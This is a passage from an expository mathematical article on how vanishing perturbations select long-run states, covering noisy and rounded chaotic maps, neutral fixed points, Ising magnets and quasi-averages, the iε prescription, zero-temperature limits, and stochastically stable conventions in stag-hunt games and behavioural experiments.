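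The point mass at the resting point is the only invariant measure on this attractor, so every vanishing noise selects it. It is not an SRB measure, because it has positive expansion but zero entropy. With noise, entropy and total expansion are equal and both tend to zero as ε → 0, so expansion is discontinuous at ε = 0.

The convergence is slow. Noise of size ε keeps paths from regularly passing much closer than ε, so a visit lasts for a time of order log(1/ε). The share of time spent elsewhere is of order 1/log(1/ε). Reducing ε from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only halves this share.

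### Rounding selects the wrong measure

A computer that stores N binary digits rounds the starting point to N digits. Each doubling removes the first digit, and the computer fills the free place at the end with a zero. After N steps, only zeros are left and the orbit stays at 0. With the 53 digits of standard double precision, this takes about 53 steps, or a few more for small numbers, which have extra zeros at the front. For example, the computer stores 0.1 as a fraction with denominator 2⁵⁵, which reaches 0 after 55 doublings. After the first doubling, the orbit of the exact number 1/10 cycles forever through 1/5, 2/5, 4/5 and 3/5.

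According to *The Bootstrap for Dynamical Systems* (2021), John von Neumann proposed the doubling map as a random number generator. In software that generates starting points with 32 binary digits, the map produces only zeros after 32 steps. With N digits, this happens after N steps, so higher precision only delays it. The long-run distribution is therefore the point mass at 0 for every N, and so is its limit as N goes to infinity. If the number of steps is instead held fixed while N goes to infinity, the computed orbit converges to the true one.

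Now suppose the computer fills the free place with a random digit instead of a zero. After N steps, the state is equally likely to be any of the 2^N numbers with N digits, and this distribution converges to the uniform measure as N grows. The choice of last digit changes a number by at most 2^(−N), but zeros lead to the point mass and random digits lead to the uniform measure. The theorems for noise with a density do not apply to ordinary rounding, because under rounding the current state determines the next one.

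Ah-Weng and Coveney (2026), in *On the statistical reliability of chaotic simulations at reduced precision*, followed all 1,065,353,217 single-precision numbers from 0 to 1. After 149 doublings, all were at 0. Stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the result is correct on average, made no difference, because doubling a binary number requires no rounding.

Computed orbits of other maps can also have the wrong long-run averages. *Giga-Periodic Orbits for Weakly Coupled Tent and Logistic Discretized Maps* (2007) reports a double-precision experiment by Oscar Lanford on a version of the logistic map x → 4x(1 − x). Of 1,000 random starting points, 890 ended at a fixed point and 108 entered a single cycle of 3,490,273 steps. In exact arithmetic, the fixed point repels nearby orbits, and typical orbits do not settle into either one.

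Computing with more digits does not always make the result more accurate. Ah-Weng and Coveney measured the error of a computed distribution as the average distance probability would have to move to correct it. For the logistic map, the long-run error was 0.016 with 23 digits but 0.097 with 24. With 24 digits and evenly spread starting points, the average over the first 95 steps was about 200 times more accurate than the long-run average. Many short runs can therefore be more accurate than a few long ones.

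Stochastic rounding helps some maps, but only if the precision is high enough. One example is the map that multiplies by the golden ratio, about 1.618, and drops the whole-number part. With 24 digits, stochastic rounding made the error after 10,000 steps about 165 times smaller than ordinary rounding did, but with 11 digits it made the error 2.4 times larger. Computers represent 0 exactly, so stochastic rounding adds no noise there, and an orbit that reaches 0 never leaves.

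### Neutral fixed points

Noise that vanishes at a fixed point can also change the selection when the state is continuous. Araujo and Tahzibi, in *Stochastic stability at the boundary of expanding maps*, study a map on a circle of length 1,

T(x) = x + 2^α x^(1+α) for 0 ≤ x < 1/2,

with the mirror image on the other half. The slope is greater than 1 everywhere except at the fixed point 0, where it equals 1. Such a fixed point is called neutral.

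Orbits leave a neutral fixed point slowly, taking about x^(−α)/(α2^α) steps from a small distance x. For x = 0.0001, this is about 140 steps for α = 1/2 and 5,000 for α = 1, compared with about 12 for the doubling map. When orbits return near 0, their distances from it are spread roughly evenly, so the mean length of a visit behaves like the integral of x^(−α) near 0. For α < 1 this integral is finite, and the map has an SRB measure with a density, which describes the averages from almost every starting point. For α ≥ 1 the integral is infinite, and the point mass at 0 is the only physical measure.

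The entropy test can't always identify the limit here. The point mass at the neutral point has zero expansion and zero entropy, so it passes the test, as does any mixture of it with the SRB measure. For noise that shifts the whole circle by a random amount that has a density, Araujo and Tahzibi proved that the limit is the point mass if α ≥ 1. For α < 1, they proved only that every limit is a mixture of the two measures, possibly with all the weight on one of them.

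Shen and van Strien (2012), in *On stochastic stability of expanding circle maps with neutral fixed points*, showed that when α < 1 and the shifts are distributed uniformly between −ε and ε, the limit is the SRB measure alone. A rough estimate explains why the point mass gets no weight. The noise dominates the map's motion only within a distance r of 0, and r shrinks with ε. An orbit enters this region with a probability of order r per step and stays for about r^(−α) steps, so the fraction of time it spends there is about r^(1−α). When α < 1, this fraction tends to 0 as ε does.

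Shen and van Strien's theorem also covers many other kinds of noise, provided that the noise spreads out the next state enough from every point. Noise that leaves 0 fixed violates this condition, and Araujo and Tahzibi show that such noise can reverse the selection. They let the slope at 0 vary randomly within a range just below 1, and this range approaches 1 as ε goes to 0. The fixed point then attracts nearby orbits. For example, if α = 1/2 and the slope never exceeds 0.99, every orbit that comes within about 0.00005 of 0 converges to it. Almost every orbit eventually comes close enough to converge, so the noise selects the point mass at 0 for every ε, even though the map without noise has an SRB measure.

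Cowieson and Young consider maps of a two-dimensional torus that contract in one direction at every point and expand in another at every point except one neutral fixed point. These maps have no SRB measure, and the point mass at the fixed point is stochastically stable for smooth noise with a density.

### Several attractors and conservative flows

If a system has two separate attractors and the noise is bounded and small enough, a state near one never reaches the other. Each attractor has its own stationary distribution, and the limit depends on where the system starts. With unbounded noise such as Brownian motion, the state eventually visits both, and the limit depends on how hard it is for the noise to push the state out of each attractor, as it does for two wells.

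Conservative flows preserve volume, or more generally a measure with a positive density, and have no attractors. Qi, Shen and Yi (2025) prove in *Stochastic stability of physical measures in conservative systems* that if such a measure is physical, it is stochastically stable for a large class of Brownian noise. The noise may vary with position but must push in every direction. Unlike most earlier theorems, this one requires no assumption about expanding or contracting directions.

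They also construct a flow with two physical measures, neither of which is stable. The space consists of two chambers, and the flow mixes each one thoroughly but never crosses the wall between them. With noise, particles cross the wall. The limiting density must be constant within each chamber because of the mixing, and their estimates imply that it cannot jump at the wall. The density is therefore the same in both chambers, so the limit is a mixture of the two physical measures weighted by volume, for every noise in the class.

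Qi and colleagues prove that the distribution approaches its stationary form at least as fast as e^(−Cε²t) for some constant C, so this takes a time of at most order 1/ε². Crossing between two wells takes a time of order exp(V/ε²), because a particle must climb a barrier, which the particles here don't have to do. Over times much shorter than 1/ε², a particle's averages may still reflect only the chamber in which it started.

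When a conservative flow preserves many densities, different kinds of noise can select different ones. For example, if particles on a torus move at constant speed in the x direction while y stays fixed, every density that depends only on y is invariant. If we add Brownian noise whose variance in the y direction is ε²σ²(y) per unit of time, the stationary density is proportional to 1/σ²(y) for every ε, so particles accumulate where the noise is weakest. By choosing σ, we can obtain any positive, sufficiently smooth density in y. Qi and colleagues prove that suitable noise can likewise select any sufficiently regular positive invariant density of a conservative flow.

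## A magnet in a vanishing field

The state of a magnet depends strongly on the perturbation, unlike the long-run averages of many chaotic systems. Reversing a tiny magnetic field reverses the magnetization that remains when the field is gone. This dependence is useful because both directions of magnetization occur in real magnets.

### The mean-field magnet

In the Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz introduced in 1920, a magnet consists of N atoms, each with a spin of +1 (up) or −1 (down). In the mean-field version, every spin interacts equally with all the others. Let m be the average of the spins, called the magnetization, and let h be the strength of an external magnetic field. The energy is

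E = −N(m²/2 + hm),

which is low when the spins agree with one another and with the field. At temperature T, each arrangement of spins has a probability proportional to e^(−E/T). This is the Gibbs distribution.

If h = 0, reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so each arrangement is as likely as its reverse. The average of m is therefore zero at every temperature for any finite N.

This average says little about a typical arrangement. The number of arrangements with magnetization m is roughly e^(NS(m)), where S is the entropy per spin, which is largest at m = 0. The probability of m is therefore roughly proportional to

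exp(N[m²/(2T) + hm/T + S(m)]).

The slope of S is −artanh(m), so the bracket can have a maximum only where

m = tanh((m + h)/T).

For h = 0 and T ≥ 1, the only solution is m = 0. Below the critical temperature T = 1 there are two more, m* and −m*. At half the critical temperature, the equation is m = tanh(2m). Iterating from m = 1 gives 0.964, 0.959, 0.958 and so on, converging to m* ≈ 0.957, where about 98 percent of the spins point the same way. Zero is still a solution, but the probability now has a minimum there. With 100 spins, a magnetization of 0.96 is about 5 × 10¹⁴ times as likely as an even split.

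A weak field multiplies the odds of up over down by exp(2Nhm*/T), so the average magnetization is close to

m* tanh(Nhm*/T).

At T = 1/2 the average is about 0.18 for Nh = 0.1, 0.92 for Nh = 1 and 0.957 for Nh = 10. If h goes to 0 with N fixed, the average goes to 0. If N goes to infinity first and then h goes to 0, the limit is the spontaneous magnetization, which *Statistical Physics* (2013) derives as m* for positive h and −m* for negative h. A cubic centimetre of iron contains about 10²³ atoms (Friedli and Velenik, 2017). For that many spins, a field 10⁻²² times as strong as the combined pull of all the other spins, when aligned, makes the odds about e³⁸ to 1 that the magnetization points along the field rather than against it.

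Above the critical temperature, the sign of the field doesn't matter in the limit. At T = 2, for example, m is close to h when the field is weak, so m tends to 0 as h tends to 0 from either side.

The jump also occurs when spins on a square grid interact only with their nearest neighbours, rather than with every other spin. At half the critical temperature, a formula that Friedli and Velenik give for the infinite magnet yields a magnetization of (63/64)^(1/8), or about 0.998. In a one-dimensional chain, however, the magnetization vanishes with the field at every positive temperature.

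### Quasi-averages

In 1961 Nikolai Bogoliubov turned this procedure into a general method. To get a quasi-average, we add to the energy a small term of strength ν that breaks its symmetry, compute an average in a volume V, let V go to infinity, and only then let ν go to 0.

A quasi-average can depend on the added term if the symmetry changes the quantity we are averaging, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics explains in *Quasi-averages, method of*. Reversing all spins changes the sign of m, so at T = 1/2 its quasi-average can be 0.957 or −0.957, depending on the sign of the field. The reversal doesn't change m², whose quasi-average is about 0.917 for either sign. We also have to specify how the added term vanishes, because m has no limit if the field keeps changing sign as it shrinks.

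*On ergodic states, spontaneous symmetry breaking and the Bogoliubov quasi-averages* (Wreszinski and Zagrebnov, 2016) shows that the method selects pure phases. A pure phase is an equilibrium state that is not a mixture of others, and in an infinite sample its magnetization doesn't fluctuate. The zero-field state of the Ising magnet is not pure below the critical temperature. Its magnetization is m* or −m* with probability one half each, so at T = 1/2 the variance stays near 0.917 however large the magnet is. In a ferromagnet whose spins can point in any direction in space, a vanishing field selects the phase magnetized along the field's direction. The zero-field state is the average of these phases over all directions.

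The added term must break the symmetry between the possible answers. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, so on a chessboard the spins on black squares point up and those on white squares point down, or the reverse. Both patterns have as many spins up as down, so a weak uniform field does not select either one, just as adding εx² did not select between the minimizers −1 and +1. A field that points up on black squares and down on white squares does select one.

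A gas of bosons, particles that can share a quantum state, provides another example. When the density ρ exceeds a critical value ρ_c, the excess can collect in the state of lowest energy and form a condensate. The condensate has a phase angle φ, which has no effect on the energy, much like the direction of a magnet. Wreszinski and Zagrebnov add a source of strength λ and angle φ. In an infinite volume, the source gives the condensate an amplitude of λ/|μ|, where μ is the chemical potential, a parameter that adjusts to keep the density at ρ. For small λ,

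ρ ≈ ρ_c + λ²/μ².

As λ goes to 0, so does μ, but their ratio tends to √(ρ − ρ_c) and the amplitude keeps the angle φ. Setting λ = 0 from the start would make the ratio 0/0. If the source acts on a state whose energy stays above the minimum in the limit, it contributes nothing, and the quasi-average equals the ordinary average.

The method does not detect some symmetry breaking. *Symmetry breaking at a topological phase transition* (2022) describes a case in which the average size of the magnetization vanishes as the system grows, but the fluctuations in its direction vanish faster. In a large finite sample, the magnetization therefore has a definite direction, even though taking the volume to infinity and then the field to 0 gives zero magnetization.

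### Why both signs are right

3ε/ε and ε²/ε gave different values for 0/0, so 0/0 had no value. The magnet's two limits, +m* and −m*, also differ, but both describe possible states. Friedli and Velenik point out that we can in principle magnetize a magnet in any chosen direction by applying a field in that direction and slowly reducing it to zero. The remaining magnetization is +m* or −m*, depending on the direction of the field.

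The symmetric answer, zero, is the average over many magnets whose directions we don't know. *Emergent phenomena in Nature* (2022) calls the corresponding mixed state "unphysical" and associates symmetry breaking with sensitivity to small perturbations. On this view, a theory that gave the same limit for every field would fail to capture symmetry breaking.

We can thus find the possible phases by trying every direction of the field. We only need a physical reason to prefer one direction when we want to predict the phase of a particular magnet, and that reason has to come from the magnet's history or the stray fields around it.

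### The iε prescription

An imaginary perturbation can also select one of several solutions. The equation x·u(x) = 1 gives u = 1/x everywhere except at x = 0. There we can add any multiple of the Dirac delta function δ(x), which is zero away from 0 and has a total integral of 1, because xδ(x) = 0. Now replace x by x + iε, where i is the square root of −1 and ε is positive. This leaves one solution:

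1/(x + iε) = x/(x² + ε²) − iε/(x² + ε²).

In the first term, the large positive and negative values on the two sides of 0 cancel. It tends to the principal value P(1/x), which we integrate by leaving out a symmetric gap around 0 and then shrinking the gap. The fraction ε/(x² + ε²) is a peak of height 1/ε with a width of order ε, and its area is π for every ε. The limits for the two signs are therefore

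1/(x ± iε) → P(1/x) ∓ iπδ(x),

a formula for which Haber (2026), in *Generalized Functions for Physics*, gives several proofs. The two limits differ by 2πiδ(x). For example, the integral from −1 to 1 tends to −iπ for 1/(x + iε) and to +iπ for 1/(x − iε), although both functions tend to 1/x at every x other than 0.

For waves, the sign determines the direction of travel. Suppose a motor shakes an infinitely long string at x = 0, and write the displacement as u(x)e^(−iωt). With a suitable choice of units,

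u″ + k²u = −δ(x),

where k is 2π divided by the wavelength. One solution is (i/2k)e^(ik|x|), in which waves travel outward from the motor. Another is −(i/2k)e^(−ik|x|), in which waves arrive from infinity and converge on it. Any weighted average of the two is also a solution.

Friction changes k² to k² + iε with ε > 0, whose square root is about k + iε/(2k). This multiplies the outgoing wave by e^(−ε|x|/(2k)) and the incoming wave by e^(+ε|x|/(2k)). Only the outgoing wave stays bounded, so it is the limit as friction vanishes. A negative ε selects the incoming wave, and Joot (2025) derives both solutions this way. If we write u as a sum of waves e^(iqx), the same iε appears in the coefficient of each wave, which is proportional to 1/(q² − k² − iε).

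The Encyclopedia of Mathematics, in *Limit-absorption principle*, traces the method to a 1905 paper by W. Ignatowsky. For a broad class of equations with several families of waves, the perturbation can have a different sign for each family, and each sign determines that family's direction of travel. In the limit, all perturbations in the class with the same signs select the same solution.

Without friction, the wave equation is symmetric under time reversal, just as the magnet without a field is symmetric under reversing its spins. Both magnetic phases are easy to produce, but an incoming wave would have to arrive from both ends of the string with exactly the right timing. Friction removes energy, so ε cannot be negative, much as the second law rules out negative viscosity in a shock.

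### Low temperatures with no limit

Temperature can itself be the perturbation. At T = 0 a system is in a ground state, an arrangement with the lowest possible energy. There may be many ground states. At any positive temperature the Gibbs distribution also includes other arrangements, and we can ask which ground states remain as T goes to 0. Brémont proved that this distribution always has a limit for a chain of spins with finitely many possible values and interactions of limited range.

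In *Chaotic temperature dependence at zero temperature*, van Enter and Ruszel gave the first proven example without a limit. Their spins are arrows that can point in any direction in a plane, and the energy depends on the angle between neighbours. The energy has a series of wells, centred alternately on opposite and parallel arrows. Well n lies 2^(−(n+1)) above the lowest energy and is w^(3^n) wide, where w is a small number. Each well is deeper but far narrower than the one before, and parallel and opposite arrows have the same lowest energy.

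In one dimension the angles between successive neighbours are independent, so we can calculate which well wins. The probability of well n is roughly proportional to its width times exp(−2^(−(n+1))/T). Well n + 1 overtakes well n when

1/T = 8 · 6^n · log(1/w).

The favoured arrangement therefore changes each time the temperature falls by another factor of six. With w = 0.1, most neighbours are opposite at T = 0.02, parallel at T = 0.004 and opposite again at T = 0.0006. Van Enter and Ruszel prove that such alternation occurs in every dimension.

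Continuous angles are not essential. Chazottes and Hochman (2009), in *On the zero-temperature limit of Gibbs states*, found a similar alternation in a chain of zeros and ones whose interactions weaken exponentially with distance. The ground states consist of blocks from two families. Blocks in family A are more than two thirds zeros, and blocks in family B less than one third. The construction builds longer blocks in stages:

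- At odd stages, a new A block repeats a single old A block many times, while a new B block combines old B blocks in any order. If each family had two blocks and a new block contains 1,000 of them, this leaves two A blocks but creates 2^1000 B blocks.
- At even stages, the roles are reversed.

As the temperature falls, longer blocks start to matter. Their energies are nearly equal, so the Gibbs distribution favours the family with more blocks, and the chain alternates between mostly zeros and mostly ones. The proof uses a temperature of 2^(−3ℓ) for blocks of length ℓ, which is about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹ when ℓ = 100.

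Chazottes and Hochman also proved that the limit can fail to exist for interactions of limited range in three or more dimensions. *On the absence of zero-temperature limit of equilibrium states for finite-range interactions* (Chazottes and Shinoda, 2020) extends this to two dimensions. *Zero-Temperature Chaos in Bidimensional Models with Finite-Range Potentials* (Barbieri, Bissacot and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-dimensional example that oscillates between two ground states.

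These failures are more serious than the ambiguity of the Ising magnet. Below the magnet's critical temperature, we could prevent convergence by choosing the up phase at some temperatures and the down phase at others, but we could obtain a limit by keeping to one phase. Chazottes and Hochman stress that in their higher-dimensional examples, no choice of equilibrium states that look the same throughout space converges.

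They depend on a tie between ground states. *On the zero-temperature limit of one-dimensional Gibbs measures* (2007) notes that a typical interaction in a broad class of one-dimensional models has a single ground state, which guarantees convergence. In van Enter and Ruszel's model, we could break the tie by lowering the energy of parallel neighbours by a fixed amount, however small. Neighbours would then be parallel at all low enough temperatures. Raising their energy instead would make neighbours opposite. Either change would restore the limit, but its sign would determine the answer, so we would need a physical reason for choosing that sign.

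Temperature is as real as friction, so even a physically justified perturbation can fail to select an answer. Wreszinski and Zagrebnov cite the third law of thermodynamics to argue that the states at positive temperature are fundamental and that ground states should be defined as their limits, along a suitable sequence of temperatures if necessary. A real sample always has a positive temperature, and at most temperatures van Enter and Ruszel's model predicts clearly whether neighbours are parallel or opposite. But we have to know the temperature to make that prediction, just as we have to know the noise level in the chessboard flow.

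## Conventions in a population that makes rare mistakes

A population can settle into one of several conventions, and it stays there forever if nobody makes a mistake. If people do make mistakes, the population eventually moves from one convention to another. As mistakes become rarer, it usually spends almost all of its time in a single convention. Which convention that is depends on how the rate of mistakes varies between situations.

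### A stag hunt with 100 players

Suppose 100 players meet at random in pairs and choose between two actions, A and B. A player who chooses A gets 4 if the partner also chooses A and 0 otherwise. A player who chooses B always gets 3. This game is called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

If everyone plays A, a player who switches to B gets 3 instead of 4. If everyone plays B, a player who switches to A gets 0 instead of 3. Both conventions are therefore equilibria, and everyone prefers the first.

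In each round, every player chooses the best reply to what the others did in the previous round. If a share x of them played A, then A yields 4x on average, which is more than the 3 from B when x is above 3/4. The population therefore goes to A if more than about 75 players start with A, and to B otherwise. It then stays there, so every probability distribution over the two conventions is invariant.

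Suppose now that each player chooses the wrong action with a small probability ε, independently of the others. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced this kind of model in 1990. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob developed it in 1993, and Young did so in a separate paper that year. For every ε > 0, the population can get from any state to any other, so it has exactly one stationary distribution. A state is stochastically stable if its probability in this distribution approaches a positive number as ε goes to 0.

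### Counting mistakes

The population leaves B only if about 75 players choose A by mistake in the same round. If fewer do, everyone returns to B in the next round. It leaves A if about 25 players choose B by mistake in the same round. There are as many ways to pick 25 players out of 100 as to pick 75, so the probability of leaving A in a given round is roughly ε^(−50) times the probability of leaving B. In the stationary distribution, crossings in the two directions balance, so B is more likely than A by the same factor. At ε = 0.01, the odds in favour of B are about 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. Only B is stochastically stable, although everyone would earn more at A.

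B is the risk-dominant action, the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either action. Against such a partner, B earns 3 on average and A earns 2. In a game with two such conventions, the risk-dominant one takes more mistakes to leave, so mistakes at a uniform rate always select it. If A earned more than 6 when both players chose it, its tipping point would fall below one half and mistakes would select A instead. With three or more conventions, we need the rooted trees of Freidlin–Wentzell theory, with each arrow weighted by the number of mistakes it requires.

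The selection can take a very long time. At ε = 0.01, a population that starts at A takes about 10²⁷ rounds to make 25 simultaneous mistakes. At ε = 0.1, it takes about 80,000 rounds. Glenn Ellison criticized the early models for this slowness in 1993, as Norman (2003) notes in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*.

The wait is much shorter if players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 players are on a circle and each plays with the player on either side. For a player with one neighbour at A and one at B, A's average payoff is 2, which is less than B's, so B is the better reply. If two adjacent players choose B by mistake in the same round, each has a neighbour at B and keeps playing it, and B spreads by one player on each side per round. At ε = 0.01, such a pair appears about once in 100 rounds, and B then takes over the circle in about 50 more rounds.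 A cannot spread this way, because it is the better reply only if both neighbours play it.

Intermediate conventions also shorten the wait. A change that needs 30 simultaneous mistakes takes about ε^(−30) rounds. Ellison showed that the wait falls to the order of ε^(−10) rounds if the population can stop at two conventions on the way, each of which takes 10 mistakes to reach and 10 to leave.

### Mistake rates that vary between states

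This assumes that players make mistakes at the same rate in every state. *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* (Bergin and Lipman, 1996) drops that assumption. Suppose mistakes occur at rate ε⁴ when A is the better reply and at rate ε when B is. Leaving A still takes 25 mistakes, but their probability is now of order (ε⁴)²⁵ = ε¹⁰⁰, while the probability of leaving B is still of order ε⁷⁵. A is now harder to leave, so vanishing mistakes select it.

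The switch occurs when the rate near A is ε³. If we treat the two counts as exactly 75 and 25, both probabilities are of order ε⁷⁵, and constant factors determine the odds. With a rate of cε³ near A, the odds of A over B tend to c^(−25) to 1. They are even for c = 1 and about 14 to 1 for c = 0.9, so varying c can give A any limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

Bergin and Lipman's theorem covers every system with finitely many states. It gives each state its own mistake rate, under three assumptions:

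- When all the rates are positive, the system can get from any state to any other.
- The transition probabilities change continuously with the rates, and setting all the rates to zero restores the original system.
- The rate in one state affects only the moves out of that state.

If mistake rates can vary without restriction, then for every invariant distribution of the mistake-free system, we can choose positive mistake rates that shrink to zero so that the stationary distributions of the system with mistakes converge to it. Mistakes therefore don't narrow down the possible answers unless we restrict how their rates vary.

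For two conventions, A and B, the idea of the proof is to fix the sum of their mistake rates at a small number δ and vary how it is divided between them, while keeping the rates in all other states positive. If the rate at A is zero, the population never leaves A once it gets there, so A has a long-run probability of 1. That probability falls to 0 when the rate at B is zero instead. It changes continuously between these two cases, so every value from 0 to 1 occurs for some division of δ, however small δ is. For more than two conventions, Bergin and Lipman use a fixed-point theorem to show that every distribution still occurs.

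The theorem requires mistake rates that vanish at different speeds. Suppose instead that their ratio is fixed, with a rate of ε/10⁶ near A and ε near B. Leaving A still has a probability of order ε²⁵, so B is still selected as ε goes to zero. But B is the more likely convention only when ε is below about 0.001. At ε = 0.01, the odds are about 10⁵⁰ to 1 in favour of A.

The reversal has the same cause as the one in the two-well system when the noise variance depends on position. If we write ε as e^(−1/η), then η corresponds to the variance, and replacing ε with ε⁴ divides η by four.

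Mistake rates could plausibly differ between situations. If mistakes are experiments, players at A have little reason to make them, since they already earn the highest payoff in the game, while players at B might hope to reach A. If mistakes are errors of calculation, they should be more common in complicated situations. Bergin and Lipman also mention the opposing view that mistakes are pure noise and should have the same rate everywhere. They argue that deciding between such views requires a model of what mistakes are and why they happen.

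### Mistakes that depend on what they cost

One reply to Bergin and Lipman was to derive the mistake rates from payoffs. In 1998 Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull modelled players who weigh the payoff they would lose by a mistake against the effort of avoiding it. These players make fewer mistakes at the risk-dominant equilibrium, which strengthens the original selection. In the stag hunt, a player who makes a mistake loses 3 at B but only 1 at A, so players are more careful at B.

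Ivar Kolstad objects that this result follows from the assumption that players focus on payoff losses when they choose their mistake rates, not from the cost of effort. This matters in the stag hunt because players earn more at A but lose more by a mistake at B. If they were careful in proportion to their earnings, they would make fewer mistakes at A, but A still might not win. For example, with mistake rates of ε⁴ where players earn 4 and ε³ where they earn 3, leaving A has a probability of order ε¹⁰⁰ and leaving B one of order ε²²⁵, so B still wins when ε is small.

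The best-known payoff-dependent model is logit choice, which Lawrence Blume applied to this problem in 1993. One player at a time reconsiders, and picks an action that pays d less than the other with probability

1/(1 + e^(d/η)).

For small η this is close to e^(−d/η), so we can treat d as the resistance of the mistake. In probit choice, where players misjudge each payoff by a small, normally distributed error, the resistance is d²/4. With uniform mistakes, the resistance is 1 whatever the loss.

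Under logit choice, we measure the difficulty of leaving a convention by adding up the payoff losses from the mistakes needed to leave it. The first player to leave B loses 3, and the loss falls steadily to zero as the number of A players approaches 75, so the total is about 75 × 1.5 = 112.5. When players leave A, the loss falls from 1 to zero over 25 players, for a total of 12.5.

| Mistakes | Cost of one mistake | Leaving B | Leaving A | Ratio |
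|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 75 | 25 | 3 |
| Logit | d | 112.5 | 12.5 | 9 |
| Probit | d²/4 | 56.3 | 2.1 | 27 |

All three models select B, and the selection is clearer the more a mistake's probability depends on the payoff loss. *Orders of limits for stationary distributions, stochastic dominance, and stochastic stability* (Sandholm, 2010) proves a more general result. If players in a large population meet at random, every rule selects the risk-dominant convention as long as a player's chance of a mistake depends only on the payoff loss and vanishes at least as fast for larger losses. This holds in the stag hunt because, for any given size of loss, players face losses at least that large at more points on the way out of B than on the way out of A.

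Norman describes a more general analysis by Blume, in which the same convention is selected under all noise that meets a symmetry condition. Roughly, the chance of a mistake must depend on the payoff difference in the same way for both actions. The ε⁴ rule violates this condition, because a mistake that lowers the payoff by 1 has a rate of ε⁴ when A is the better action but ε when B is.

Agreement between the rules also depends on random matching, which makes payoffs linear in the share of players choosing each action. Sandholm (2006), in *Simple Formulas for Stationary Distributions and Stochastically Stable States*, discusses a nonlinear game from Blume's later paper "How noise matters". One action always pays 1, and the other pays ax², where x is the share of players who choose it. For a = 3.5, the tipping point is at x ≈ 0.53. In a population of 100, leaving the safe action takes about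 53 mistakes and leaving the other takes 47, so uniform mistakes select the safe action. Logit choice weights each mistake by the payoff it loses. These losses total about 36 for leaving the safe action and 52 for leaving the other, whose advantage beyond the tipping point is large, so logit choice selects the other action. The two rules disagree for every a between 3 and 4.

Sandholm (2010) constructs a game with three candidate states in which uniform, logit and probit mistakes each select a different one. He also shows that, in a two-action coordination game, all such rules select a given convention exactly when, for every a ≥ 0, its action has a payoff advantage of more than a in at least as many states as the other action does. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, concludes from the literature that these methods will not produce a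 robust general theory of selection, and instead calculates the selected convention separately for each mistake model in games between two distinct populations.

### Large populations and noise that doesn't vanish

A population model has two natural limits, one as the population size goes to infinity and the other as the noise goes to zero. For two-action games with the noisy best replies described above, Sandholm proves that taking these limits in either order, or both at once, gives the same result.

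Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson found that the order of the two limits can matter if players imitate each other. Suppose each action pays more when it is rare, so that payoffs favour a mixed population. When everyone does the same thing, imitators have nobody different to copy, so nothing changes without mistakes. If the mistake rate goes to zero first, the population spends almost all its time in such a uniform state. If the population size goes to infinity first, the population stays near the mixture. *Stochastic Imitative Game Dynamics with Committed Agents* (Sandholm, 2012) removes the dependence on the order by adding, for each action, at least one agent who always plays it.

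Real people make mistakes at a rate that doesn't go to zero, so it also matters which state is selected in a large population at a fixed noise level. Sandholm's 2006 paper shows that this depends on a term that reflects payoffs and the choice rule, and on an entropy term. The entropy term favours mixed states because there are many more ways to divide a population evenly than to have everyone do the same thing, and it has more weight when there is more noise. In one of his examples with logit choice, a uniform state is selected when the noise level is below about 0.06, and a nearly even mixture is selected above it. For any positive noise level, however low, he can construct a game in which the selection switches at that level.

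The choice between two uniform conventions is more robust. The entropy term is the same for both, so it favours neither. If a small amount of uniform or logit noise selects B, more noise may move the population towards a mixture, but it will not select A.

### How people deviate in experiments

Experiments can test whether people's mistakes fit any of these models. *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (Mäs and Helbing, 2020) reports two studies with 260 participants in groups of 20. Each participant had four neighbours in a computer network and chose between two colours in each of 150 rounds. A choice earned one point for every neighbour who chose the same colour, plus a bonus if it was the participant's assigned colour. Participants saw only their neighbours' previous choices, and 96 percent of decisions were best replies to those choices.

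In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) analysed the remaining 4 percent. Subjects deviated less often when they would lose more points by doing so, as logit choice predicts. Under the logit rule that Mäs and Helbing fitted to the data, the probability of a deviation is about 18 percent when it loses one point and about 1 percent when it loses three. Mäs and Nax also found signs of trial and error, and differences between individuals.

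In the first study, these rare deviations changed the outcome as the theory predicts. With a bonus of one point, best replies alone would have kept a group divided, but two deviations could start a cascade, and all three groups soon agreed on one colour. With a bonus of three points, deviations could not spread, and all three groups stayed divided.

In the second study, Mäs and Helbing linked participants only to people with the opposite assigned colour. If everyone starts with their own colour, each participant sees four neighbours with the other colour. The best reply is to switch, so in every round everyone switches and nobody matches. With a bonus of one point, the model predicts that this continues even with random mistakes. But the participants could see the pattern and broke it deliberately, and all three groups quickly agreed on a colour. A small share of deviations can therefore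 lead to a different outcome if the deviations are not random.

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, found deliberate deviations too. They ran 12 sessions of 200 rounds, each with 20 participants who all interacted with one another. Everyone wanted to coordinate, but two groups preferred different actions. More than 92 percent of choices were best replies to the previous round. The deviations had several patterns:

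- When the best reply was a group's preferred action, its members deviated 1 to 9 percent of the time, depending on the game. When it was the other group's preferred action, they deviated 13 to 79 percent of the time.
- After a deviation, participants deviated again in the next round about half of the time. After a best reply, they deviated only 3 to 4 percent of the time.
- Deviations became rarer as the session went on.

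No session fitted the logit model. The deviation rate did not depend on the payoff of the deviating action. Over all sessions, it was lower when the best reply paid more, but this result comes mainly from one of the three games. Lim and Neary suggest that their experiment was better suited to detecting an effect of payoffs than Mäs and Nax's, because it had many more payoff levels. In exit surveys, some participants said they had deviated to signal their unhappiness with the current state.

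In all three games, the populations eventually settled on the convention that uniform mistakes select, whereas logit choice selects a different one in the third game. This is weak evidence for uniform mistakes, because the prediction is about an unlimited number of rounds and the individual deviations were far from uniform.

Deliberate deviations could make A more likely in the stag hunt. Everyone prefers A, so players would have a reason to deviate from B but not from A. However, the deviation rates would have to differ greatly. If players at B deviate 8 percent of the time, about the average in Lim and Neary's sessions, A is the more likely convention only if players at A deviate less than once in 2,000 choices. If players at B deviate 20 percent of the time, the threshold at A is about once in 150. These figures assume independent mistakes. If players repeat their deviations, as Lim and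 Neary's participants did, mistakes can build up over several rounds and both conventions become easier to leave.

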